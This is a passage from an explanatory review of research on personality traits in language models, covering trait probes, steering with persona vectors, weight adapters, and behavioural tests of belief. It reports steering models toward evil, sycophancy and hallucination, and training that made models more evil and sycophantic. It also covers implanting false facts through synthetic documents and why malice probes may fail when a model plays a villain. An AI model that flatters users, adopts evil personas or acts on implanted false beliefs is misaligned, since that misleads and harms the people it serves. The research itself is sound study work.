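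The directions generalised beyond the questionnaire. Frising and Balcells tested them on adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, and they separated the two groups cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. By contrast, the directions along which activations varied most had little relation to the trait scores. Llama supplied both the scores and the descriptions, so the trait directions reflect how Llama characterises Tony Soprano, for example, which might differ from how a viewer would. The adjective test also shows only that the network represents what trait words mean, which any good language model has to do.

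The same directions were much less useful for steering. In one task, Llama had to choose the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Adding the best extraversion direction moved its choices in steps from one end of the scale to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the direction had no effect at any strength the researchers tried. On open questions, the researchers saw little change when they read the steered answers, and stronger steering produced gibberish.

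Llama may barely use these directions when it writes freely, but the method could also explain the result. Frising and Balcells added the directions only at the last token of the prompt, and they had fitted them for prediction, which can be the wrong choice for steering, as the example of (1, −1) shows. The method matters in other models too. *The Steerable Self* compares several kinds of intervention in small Llama models and reports that adding a direction to the activations changed Big Five expression most consistently, while probe steering was unreliable.

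### Are trait directions independent?

If a network stored the Big Five separately, the directions representing them would be roughly perpendicular, and a developer could adjust one trait without changing the others. Researchers disagree about whether this is true.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *PERSONA* that personality traits correspond to approximately independent directions inside the model. They extracted ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each of five traits, using the "persona vectors" method, which contrasts responses that express a trait with responses that suppress it. Some directions overlapped. "Nervous" and "careless" pointed partly the same way, perhaps because writers often describe anxious people as distracted. To test for independence, they kept the "outgoing" direction at a fixed strength and varied the "compassionate" one. On a scale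 from 0 to 100, each unit of the compassionate direction changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6. This test covered only one of the ten possible pairs of traits.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, using two other models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They made the five directions exactly perpendicular, steered the models towards and away from each trait, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how far each rating of Llama's answers rose or fell between negative and positive steering, with one column for each direction.

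| Change in rated | Openness direction | Conscientiousness direction | Extraversion direction | Agreeableness direction | Neuroticism direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +2.90 | +1.44 | +1.88 | +2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.90 | +2.89 | −0.38 | +2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | +3.00 | −1.11 | +3.00 | +2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | +2.70 | +2.56 | +1.25 | +3.67 | −3.13 |
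| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | +3.25 |

The openness direction changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. The original, overlapping directions had similar side effects, so making them perpendicular hardly helped.

The two studies disagree even about agreeableness and extraversion, the pair that Feng and colleagues tested. In Llama, the agreeableness direction changed extraversion two-thirds as much as it changed agreeableness, compared with about a ninth as much in Qwen. The studies differed in their models, training examples and range of behaviour. Agreeableness never fell below 80 out of 100 in Feng and colleagues' test, while Bhandari and colleagues pushed the model strongly towards both high and low agreeableness. A hostile answer is likely to seem unsociable, closed-minded and irritable as well. The judge may also rate pleasant answers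 favourably on every trait, in which case some of the interference is in the ratings.

Perpendicular directions can have the same effect because later layers process whatever a researcher adds, and can turn different additions into the same behavior. Yap found something similar with AI agents. The tool-use and risk directions were almost perpendicular (a cosine of −0.017), yet all five of Yap's directions mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or deferred to the user. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that simple attempts to steer several traits at once fail because the directions interfere, so they make the directions perpendicular. This may reduce the interference, but Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that some will often remain.

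How researchers compute the directions also affects how much they overlap. Frising and Balcells' regression directions overlapped little. Subtraction tends to produce more overlap because it includes whatever else varies with the trait, whereas regression can remove what doesn't help predict the trait. Hsu and colleagues used subtraction but randomised the other traits, and in Qwen 14B Instruct the directions still overlapped roughly as human traits correlate. Some of the overlap therefore seems to be real, at least in that model.

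Zai and colleagues approached the question from the other side by asking whether the direction for a combination of traits is just the sum of its parts. They used the eight "cognitive functions" of Jung's typology, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, which have much weaker scientific support than the Big Five. For each of 12 pairs of functions, they picked the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores and computed a joint direction from them. They then looked for the weights that made

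joint direction ≈ w₁ × first direction + w₂ × second direction

as accurate as possible. They scaled the joint direction to a length of 1, so the part left over has a length of 0 if the fit is perfect and 1 if the two directions explain nothing.

| Model | Left over, using the pair's own directions | Left over, using unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
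| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

In Llama, a remainder of 0.38 means the two directions account for 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, of the joint direction's squared length. Unrelated directions still account for about 41%, so the functions have much in common. Some of the fit follows from the design, because characters with a high combined score usually score high on at least one of the two functions. Zai and colleagues also didn't test whether the weighted sum steers a model the same way as the joint direction.

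These models probably don't represent personality as five independent traits or as a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Steering a model along a direction that researchers call "openness" may reliably change its openness but change several other things just as much.

### Representing a trait and having one

Most of the evidence for trait representations in language models concerns the traits of someone described in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues' prompts described a student, and Frising and Balcells' described a fictional character. Their probes show that a network represents that person's traits, perhaps including some inferred from the prompt rather than stated in it. A network could do this without having the traits itself, just as a biographer can know about Napoleon's ambition, and guess how he would have filled in a personality questionnaire, without being ambitious.

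The Assistant itself would have a trait in this sense only if the relevant activity were present even when the prompt describes no character, varied with the Assistant's behaviour, and helped to cause that behaviour. Frising and Balcells took a small step towards testing this with a forced-choice task that included no character description, but they only changed which statements the model picked about itself.

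The network might well use the same directions to represent the Assistant's traits as Tony Soprano's, since both are characters it can play. But we couldn't tell from a high probe reading whose trait it was. A model comforting a frightened user presumably has to represent the user's fear, so a neuroticism probe could give a high score even when the model's reply is calm.

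## Does changing an internal representation change trait expression?

To test whether a model uses the trait information that probes detect, researchers change its activations or weights and observe how its behavior changes.

### Persona vectors

The best-known method for finding a trait direction comes from *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025). It starts with the name of a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and a description of it in ordinary language. An automated pipeline turns the description into pairs of prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model answers questions under both prompts. The trait direction, called a persona vector in the paper, is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers.

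They did this mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. The choice of model to write the prompts doesn't seem to matter much, since Feng and colleagues got good results with small open models as well as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

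A persona vector can also be used to monitor a trait. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations lay along the vector before the model began its reply. The further along they were, the more strongly the reply showed the trait. However, anyone who read the system prompt could have made much the same prediction, which makes the result less impressive.

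Training is a harder test because it often changes personality in surprising ways. A model trained on maths problems with wrong answers became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Across the training sets, the change in a trait correlated strongly with how far training had moved the activations along that trait's vector.

The vectors also helped to predict these changes before any training took place. For each training example, the researchers compared the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

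projection difference = mean of (h for the training answer − h for the model's own answer) · v/|v|,

where v is the persona vector and |v| its length. If a model's own answers average 2 along the sycophancy vector and the training answers average 5, the difference is 3, and training should make the model more sycophantic.

Anthropic tested projection difference on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples. This was still true after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

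Steering can make a model less capable. Subtracting a persona vector after training removed the unwanted trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Adding the vector during training and leaving it out afterwards worked better. The researchers compare this to a vaccine, explaining that the model doesn't have to learn to be evil to fit the data because the vector already supplies the evil. In a preliminary check with correct medical advice as the training data, the model scored 72.4 on MMLU before training, 68.8 after ordinary training and 72.3 after training with the evil vector added.

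These results come closer to showing mediation than most steering experiments do, because they connect the vector to training, an ordinary cause of personality change. Training moves the activations along the vector, the trait changes to match, and pushing the activations back reverses the change. But subtracting an evil vector might make a model less evil whatever made it evil, just as aspirin relieves a headache whatever caused it. A stricter test would hold the activations along the vector at their level before training, change nothing else, and check whether the trait returns to its old level.

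### Which traits can steering move?

Evil, sycophancy and hallucination are faults that a default chatbot mostly lacks, whereas its questionnaire profile consists largely of virtues. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the same method to 53 traits, including the Big Five, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the method to 240 traits, for a different purpose.

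They call a trait "natural" if the default model scores at least 70 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if the default model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10.

| Kind of trait | Number of traits | Natural in Qwen | Natural in gpt-oss | Mean gain in Qwen | Mean gain in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, including the Big Five | 19 | 3 | 7 | +21.4 | +11.3 |
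| Manner as a therapist | 17 | 6 | 6 | +18.4 | +11.6 |
| Manner as a primary-school teacher | 8 | 6 | 7 | +8.1 | +3.7 |
| Manner as an agent | 9 | 9 | 9 | +3.8 | +2.4 |

Hyperbole increased the most in both models, by more than 40 points. Neuroticism also rose a lot in Qwen. Traits such as trustworthiness and respectfulness hardly changed.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering affects departures from a model's defaults, not the defaults themselves. Part of this result is a ceiling effect, because the researchers only steered upwards and a trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points. Steering downwards would have been more informative about the defaults. If a model stayed kind however strongly it was steered against kindness, that would suggest the default has some real influence on its behaviour.

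They also didn't try random vectors of the same length, as they acknowledge. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the increase in hyperbole comes from the vector's content and how much from disturbing the network. Some results are also odd. Adding the humour vector to gpt-oss made its replies 27 points less humorous on average. Adding two vectors to Qwen at once weakened both traits in 40 of 171 pairs, including the pair of anger and evil, which one would expect to occur together.

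### High and low reactions to the same situation

Zhang and colleagues compared reactions to the same situation to minimize irrelevant differences, such as vocabulary, in their trait directions. For 100 kinds of everyday situation, they had a language model write pairs of reactions that began with the same clause. For example, if someone needs reassurance after a break-up, the agreeable reaction is to comfort them warmly and the disagreeable one is to stick to practical matters.

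The researchers ran 500 pairs of reactions per Big Five trait through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with one reaction in each pair from each end of the trait, and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. A feature was a candidate if it was active in at least 100 of the 500 reactions at one end and in at least 80 fewer at the other.

One candidate feature was active in 88.4% of the reactions at one end of conscientiousness and 9.6% at the other, but steering with it barely changed what the model wrote. Since a feature's activity did not guarantee an effect on the output, the researchers steered with every candidate at several strengths while the model answered six open questions about the trait. A language model judged whether the answers stayed coherent and moved from one end of the trait to the other, and psychologists checked the features it accepted.

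This selection was lenient because a feature had to pass on only one of the six questions. If a useless feature had a 10% chance of passing on each question, it would have a 47% chance of passing on at least one. The language model was also much less strict than the three psychologists. Of 723 candidates, it accepted 286 and they accepted 138, with only 103 in common.

Zhang and colleagues then focused on one feature per trait. To check that these features didn't just respond to particular words, they had the 500 pairs rewritten with different wording and sentence structure. All five features still passed the threshold of 80, though some only narrowly. The gap between high and low reactions rose from 316 to 329 for conscientiousness, but fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness.

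Paraphrasing is a limited check because a paraphrase of a warm sentence still contains warm words. The agreeableness feature is often active on "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", so it could represent kind vocabulary in general. The conscientiousness feature, by contrast, is active mainly on the full stop, where the network may be summarizing the sentence.

For the steering test, the researchers used TRAIT, a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and asks for advice. The model reasons in writing and then picks an option. Here the trait score is the share of valid answers that pick a high-trait option, counting an answer as valid if it is coherent and its choice is clear. The researchers compared each feature with a mean-difference vector, the same kind of direction as a persona vector.

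| Trait | Score without steering | Feature: score down / up | Feature: valid share down / up | Mean difference: score down / up | Mean difference: valid share down / up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .71 | .63 / .78 | .994 / .942 | .42 / .81 | .987 / .993 |
| Conscientiousness | .87 | .83 / .90 | .985 / .961 | .76 / .72 | .800 / .930 |
| Extraversion | .45 | .40 / .66 | .972 / .985 | .14 / .30 | .862 / .924 |
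| Neuroticism | .21 | .10 / .44 | .944 / .961 | .13 / .93 | .283 / .141 |
| Openness | .52 | .52 / .54 | .947 / .951 | .35 / .61 | .971 / .938 |

Without steering, between 96% and 98% of the answers were valid.

The neuroticism row shows why a trait score should be read alongside the share of valid answers. Steering with the mean-difference vector gave a score of .93, but only 14.1% of the answers were valid. Many of the rest were probably like the one that repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than 20 times. Valid high-neuroticism answers made up about 13% of all answers with the vector, compared with 20% without steering and 42% with the feature.

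On agreeableness and openness, however, the mean-difference vector moved the score much further than the features did, with about as many valid answers. The openness feature had almost no effect. The comparison may also understate how well the mean-difference vector works, because the researchers applied it at whichever layer the chosen feature came from, which might not be the vector's best layer.

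Because TRAIT uses situations that played no part in selecting the features, a feature that had passed the selection by luck would probably fail here. The lenient selection therefore matters less for extraversion and neuroticism, where the effects are large. (This assumes that the researchers settled on their five features before they saw the TRAIT results.)

Zhang and colleagues also used the features on SocialEval, which tests interpersonal abilities with scripts of social situations. Going from low to high conscientiousness raised accuracy on responsibility management from .45 to .62 and on teamwork from .43 to .63. Going from low to high extraversion raised expressive skill from .41 to .52 but lowered goal regulation from .45 to .29. They argue that these gains and losses match what psychologists have found in people.

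Some of the changes in ability scores fit human patterns, but less closely than they appear to. Higher neuroticism improved the model's score on social warmth, and higher extraversion slightly lowered its score on teamwork. On anger management, the model scored .52 both unsteered and when made more agreeable, and .29 when made less agreeable, so the whole effect came from lowering agreeableness. Some of the tests also seem to have very few questions. The three scores for artistic skill (.46, .62 and .77) match 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. With so many abilities to choose from, it's easy to find some that fit a human pattern after seeing the results.

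Still, these features change more than a model's description of itself, unlike the persona prompts in Han and colleagues' experiments.

### Does the direction depend on the persona?

Researchers usually compute trait directions while the model is acting as the default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness change when the model adopts a different persona, and that the changes follow a consistent pattern across traits. The effects of steering and the usefulness of probes also differ where the directions differ.

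This matters most for monitoring. A probe for malice that works well on the Assistant may work badly when a user has persuaded the model to play a villain, which is when the probe is needed.

A direction found for the Assistant can still steer other personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction for the Assistant's preferences between tasks and used it to steer the model under six personas. Each trial pushed one task up along the direction and the other down. The model chose a task about 5% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 95% of the time under the strongest push for it. The effect was large for every persona.

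Both findings can be true because two different directions can still partly align. If a persona's direction has a cosine of .7 with the Assistant's, moving the activations along the Assistant's direction also moves them 70% as far along the persona's. A choice between two tasks may also be easier to steer than the tone of a whole reply.

When the same researchers used the preference direction to steer open-ended replies, it seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. One vector can therefore strengthen different traits, depending on which persona the model is playing. The vector might represent something like "what I would want to do", where "I" is the persona. The researchers also suggest that it may simply track how closely the model follows its persona prompt.

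### Changing the weights

*Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* compares the main ways of controlling personality in two small models. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, gave the strongest control over traits but made the models worse at other tasks. Prompting gave strong control with little loss of ability, and steering was competitive.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters (small trained changes to the weights) meant to amplify or suppress each Big Five trait. The researchers trained ten adapters, two per trait, for each of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Training for each adapter started from a "constitution", a short first-person description of a character who is high or low on one trait and ordinary on the other four. A second model wrote answers that showed the intended trait level and answers that showed the opposite, and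 training rewarded the first kind. The researchers then trained the model further on its own reflections and conversations in character. The training therefore teaches the model both how to behave and how to describe itself.

The useful thing about adapters is that one can do arithmetic with them. With two adapters, the new weights are

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂,

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each. Raising s₁ generally strengthened the trait, and a negative s₁ reversed it, so an inverted amplifier acted as a suppressor. When the researchers added a conscientiousness suppressor to an extraversion amplifier in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, conscientiousness and extraversion each ended up about where the single adapter would have put them. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

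Every adapter in Llama changed its own trait the most, but also changed at least one other. This may be because the model that wrote the training answers associated some traits with each other, as people do. Moderate adapter strengths did not noticeably reduce ability, but with five adapters at once, MMLU scores tended to drop when the strengths added up to more than about 2.

The effects extended beyond questionnaires. Earlier research had found that Gemma-3-27B expresses increasing frustration when working on a problem with no solution. One reply included the words "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". The neuroticism suppressor clearly reduced this frustration over eight turns of conversation, and the amplifier increased it. Some adapters also changed how often a model refused requests. In 15-turn conversations, an adapter kept openness low throughout, while the effect of a system prompt wore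 off.

The researchers also trained a control adapter in the same way, with a constitution that asked for no change in any of the five traits. It still had almost as much effect as the agreeableness amplifier on how often Llama apologised for a correct answer after a user wrongly objected, and it noticeably affected Gemma's frustration. An adapter's effect should therefore be measured against the control as well as the original model. By that standard, agreeableness itself explains very little of the change in apologies.

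The control adapter in *Persona Cartography* may have had an effect because its training taught it to narrate in the first person. The evidence is from *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, a draft blog post dated 8 September 2026, when some of its experiments were still running. The draft describes 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on one adjective, such as "warm" or "organised", with a version of the same method. The second stage of training, on the model's own reflections, pushed all the adapters in one shared direction. Adding this direction by itself turned ordinary advice into first-person narration. For example, "Here are a few options for the message" became "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The control adapter went through the same kind of stage.

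### Shared factors in weights and activations

The draft's main claim is that personality has a similar structure in a model's weights and in its activations. A factor analysis of the first-stage weight changes gave five factors, which the researchers call warmth, competence, fearful withdrawal, arousal and imagination. These factors resemble the Big Five only loosely. Their congruence with the human factors, where 1 is a perfect match, was between .41 and .68, below the .85 that psychologists usually want.

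The factors seem to come from the traits in the training data. When the researchers swapped the rewarded and rejected answers in half of each adapter's examples, factor analysis found no factors.

They then gave the original model each constitution as a prompt and recorded how its activations changed. After they rotated and scaled one set of trait positions to fit the other, the two sets shared 74% of their variance, compared with 4% for shuffled data. Some of this agreement must come from using the same constitutions for both. An adapter moved the activations 70% as far towards its trait as the prompt did. Using both moved them 118% as far, less than the 170% expected if the effects added up. This is consistent with the prompt and the adapter working through the same internal state, although there may also be a limit to how far the activations can move towards any trait.

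The factors differed in how selectively they steered traits. According to *Personality in weight space*, the draft's companion website, the warmth factor changed judged agreeableness about ten times as much as it changed the other four traits on average, while fearful withdrawal changed all five about equally. Combining trait directions also produced effects that differed from the sum of their separate effects by about half the size of that sum, a much less tidy result than the one in *Persona Cartography*.

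The website also compares the adapters' effects on behaviour with their effects on questionnaire scores. The researchers gave the Big Five Inventory to the models with the 100 adapters whose adjectives are standard markers of the Big Five, and had another model judge these models' replies to ordinary prompts. The correlation between score and judged behaviour was .40 for extraversion and .32 for conscientiousness, but .04 for openness and −.15 for agreeableness.

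Response bias largely explains this. Before any training, the model's average raw answer was 4.64 on forward-keyed items and 2.88 on reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues' formula gives a bias of (4.64 + 2.88)/2 − 3 = 0.76 points towards agreement. TRAIT, which asks about situations, did better and distinguished high from low adapters on all five traits. So an intervention can change trait expression without changing the trait score much, at least on a questionnaire that uses agreement ratings.

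### What does a successful intervention establish?

Pushing a model's internal representation along an agreeableness direction may make the model more agreeable, even if that direction isn't why the model is agreeable by default. Similarly, a few drinks make many people talkative, but a talkative colleague hasn't necessarily been drinking.

Successful steering also does not show that the network stores the trait along that particular direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on five traits in two models, clearly different vectors had the same effect on behaviour. This happens because, if adding some vector u makes no difference to the output, v and v + u steer equally well, and steering cannot show which of them the network uses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows four persona vectors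 through a model's training, likewise describes them as a summary of the representation and not a full account of the mechanism.

Lowering a trait score by steering doesn't show what caused the default score either. Steering with Zhang and colleagues' feature reduced agreeable choices from .71 to .63, but a strong enough push against agreeableness could do that whatever had made the score high. To find the cause, researchers would have to remove only the default model's own activation along the direction, which they could do by setting it to a neutral value, such as the average over many characters, and leaving everything else unchanged. If the agreeableness score then fell to the middle of the scale, the direction would be part of the explanation. If the score stayed high, steering along the direction would still be a good way to change agreeableness, but the direction would not explain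 the default score.

No one has shown that any of these interventions has the content of a belief. An evil vector makes certain behaviour more likely, much as higher neuroticism would, but it can't be true or false. The adapters are closer to beliefs, because their constitutions consist of statements that a model could believe about itself. But the training also includes many examples of the behaviour, so the model could learn to act anxious without concluding anything from the statement "I am anxious".

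At least some of the adapters don't seem to depend on beliefs about AI. *Persona Cartography* also tested its method on a model trained only on text from before 1930, which didn't include the idea of an AI assistant, using constitutions rewritten for "a correspondent of the year 1928". The results were mixed, but some of the adapters clearly worked.

A test for belief would have to separate the statement from the behaviour. For example, researchers would have to teach a model the axiom "My mistakes cannot be undone" without showing it any examples of worry or caution.

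## Do language models have beliefs that predict their behaviour?

Researchers might teach a model the axiom "My mistakes cannot be undone" and find that its neuroticism score rises. A new belief can explain the rise only if language models have states that count as beliefs. A model can produce a sentence without believing it, and philosophers disagree about what else belief requires.

### Behaviour or internal states?

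Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions, on the assumption that it acts rationally. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the chatbot leaves nuts out of a recipe twenty messages later, then on this view it believed that she was allergic. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, note that this view requires only the right patterns in behaviour as a whole, not any particular internal counterpart of the belief.

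Being predictable is not enough for having beliefs, since a clock is predictable and believes nothing. Wilder, a machine-learning researcher, adds in a blog post that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. So an interpretationist also needs a standard for what someone with a given belief ought to do.

Representationalists also look for an internal state that has the belief's content and plays the right part in producing behaviour, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*. In the allergy example, that would be a representation of the allergy that affects what the model writes in the recipe. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets four conditions for such a representation: it should be accurate where we would expect the system to know the truth, fit with the system's other representations, work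 across different subjects, and help to generate the output. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*.

It makes sense to apply the behavioural standard to trait scores first, because there is little point in searching a network for a belief that does not predict behaviour.

### Concepts, traits and propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He says that finding concepts in a network isn't enough to do this. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers identify the whole proposition, they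 still need to work out whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

Trait directions are even further from beliefs. Chalmers says that an SAE feature for sycophancy looks more like a character trait than a concept, because a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

In most philosophical theories, what an internal state represents depends on what it correlates with (information), how it affects later processing and behaviour (use), or both. Chalmers's best example is a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to detect from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece. The activations therefore represent the board by both standards.

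Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Current methods are far from this. A standard probe tests one proposition that the researcher has already thought of, and training it requires examples where the researcher knows whether the proposition is true. Such examples are easy to get for propositions about an Othello board, but much harder to get for a proposition like "People mostly mean well".

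Chalmers also distinguishes a lasting belief, which a network would store in its weights, from a judgement it makes on a particular occasion, which would show up in its activations. An axiom behind a personality would have to be a lasting belief. If a model's answer to a question changes with the wording, the model may have no lasting belief about it, only different judgements on different occasions.

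(One can do all this without deciding whether language models have minds. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes so undemanding that a thermostat has them: it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.)

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most direct behavioural test so far of whether a single number, the model's degree of belief in something, can predict its answers to many different questions. The test used 500 cases in each of three domains.

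| Domain | What the model reads | What it doesn't know | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's age, body mass index and other details | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game so far, as one player sees it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
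| Social science | A description of an experiment with two conditions | Whether the average outcome is higher in condition A | Which condition to follow up first |

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to estimate how likely the unknown was, as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it had to make a plain decision. In the other 12, it had to decide on stated terms, framed in one of three ways. For the kidney patient, the terms might be to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, or that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. They might also be a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. A rational agent who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three when the probability is above 20%, because the expected gain and loss are equal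 at 20% (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8).

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, for each case. The probability it states varies around z. For a yes/no decision,

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants a and b belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case. Because b is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, because a single number could encode any behaviour at all if the formula were flexible enough.

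In an invented example, the prompt that says to screen at 20% has a = 4.16 and b = 3. From a model's other answers about a patient, we infer that z = 0.30. The logit of 0.30 is −0.85, so

logit P(yes) = 4.16 + 3 × (−0.85) = 1.61,

which corresponds to a probability of about 83%. For a patient with z = 0.10, the same formula gives about 8%. The tipping point, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, is at logit(z) = −a/b = −1.39, or z = 0.20. This model therefore follows the instruction, with some noise around the threshold.

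### How well does it predict?

Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on most of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. Concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, would be 0.5 by chance. For the most capable of the nine models tested, it was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers.

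Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to change with z in the right direction, but weakly and noisily. Smolin and Wilder had to drop every case in which a model gave an unreadable answer to any of the 16 prompts. This left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so the results may overstate how well some of the weaker models did.

A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that had played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate constants for each prompt with the threshold t that the prompt implies:

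logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(t)).

Because α and β are the same for all three framings, the researchers could fit the formula on thresholds and costs, for example, and use it to predict bets. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the third. For the most capable models, these predictions explained about 60–80% of the variance, even when both the framing and the domain were new. Weaker models were considerably harder to predict.

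The tipping points help to explain why. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the thresholds in its instructions in all three framings. Weaker models treated equivalent problems differently, and often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently. A weak model's decisions can therefore depend on a belief even when the model doesn't follow the rule in the prompt.

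In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Asking a capable model how likely something is therefore works quite well for beliefs of this kind.

### A psychometric model of belief

Smolin and Wilder's model has the same structure as a model of a personality trait. The cases correspond to respondents, the prompts to questionnaire items, and z to the trait. As in the factor model, answers are assumed to be unrelated once the hidden quantity is fixed. Test designers have long used nearly the same formula to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers.

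As with a trait, a good fit doesn't show that the network contains anything corresponding to z. Smolin and Wilder agree that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

A belief has content, so we can use it to make more specific predictions than we can from a trait. If a model thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient is sick, it should accept a bet at four to one that the patient is sick. It should decline the same bet at two to one, which is worth taking only if the chance is above 33.3%. We can work this out before seeing the model's answers, but we couldn't work out from a high "cautiousness" score the odds at which the model should start accepting.

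Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers per case, to allow for a second belief or disposition, but it predicted no better. Dispositions could still have an effect, because a model that was equally cautious about every patient would just have a different value of a. Two models could agree that the risk is 30% and still make different decisions because one is more cautious, in which case both belief and disposition would be part of the explanation.

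An earlier behavioural theory, set out by Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, counted beliefs as traits. It defined character traits as consistent patterns of behaviour, including truthfulness, sycophancy, and coherent beliefs and intentions. They found that the consistency of the beliefs and intentions they inferred varied with model size, fine-tuning and prompting, and that a trait such as truthfulness can stay constant over a conversation in some contexts but mirror the model's earlier behaviour in others. The definition avoids treating models as people, but if a belief is itself a pattern of behaviour, it can't do much to explain the other patterns.

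### From one patient to the whole world

Smolin and Wilder's results concern beliefs about particular facts, such as whether one patient has kidney disease. The beliefs that might explain a personality score are general ones about the self or the world, and nobody has shown that these predict a model's behaviour in this way.

This method is hard to apply to a belief such as "People mostly mean well." Smolin and Wilder could infer z because it differed from case to case, whereas this belief would presumably be the same in all 500 cases. Researchers would have to compare different models, different personas, or one model before and after training. They would also need to know what the belief implies. Decision theory specifies exactly which bets to accept at 30%, but there is no such rule for how someone who thinks well of people would act. The item-by-item predictions for "My mistakes cannot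 be undone" are an attempt to write such a rule by hand.

The models also wrote out their reasoning before each of the 16 answers, so they may have estimated the probability afresh each time and then applied the rule in the prompt. Coherent answers produced this way would show that capable models make consistent judgements, but not that they store a lasting belief about the patient. A questionnaire that takes the most probable number as the answer does not let a model write out any reasoning first.

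### How deeply do models believe what they are taught?

Researchers can study lasting beliefs more easily when they implant the beliefs themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the real figure is 350 °F). They compared three methods: stating the fact in a system prompt, editing the weights that store a fact, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true.

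They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- generality, or whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget;
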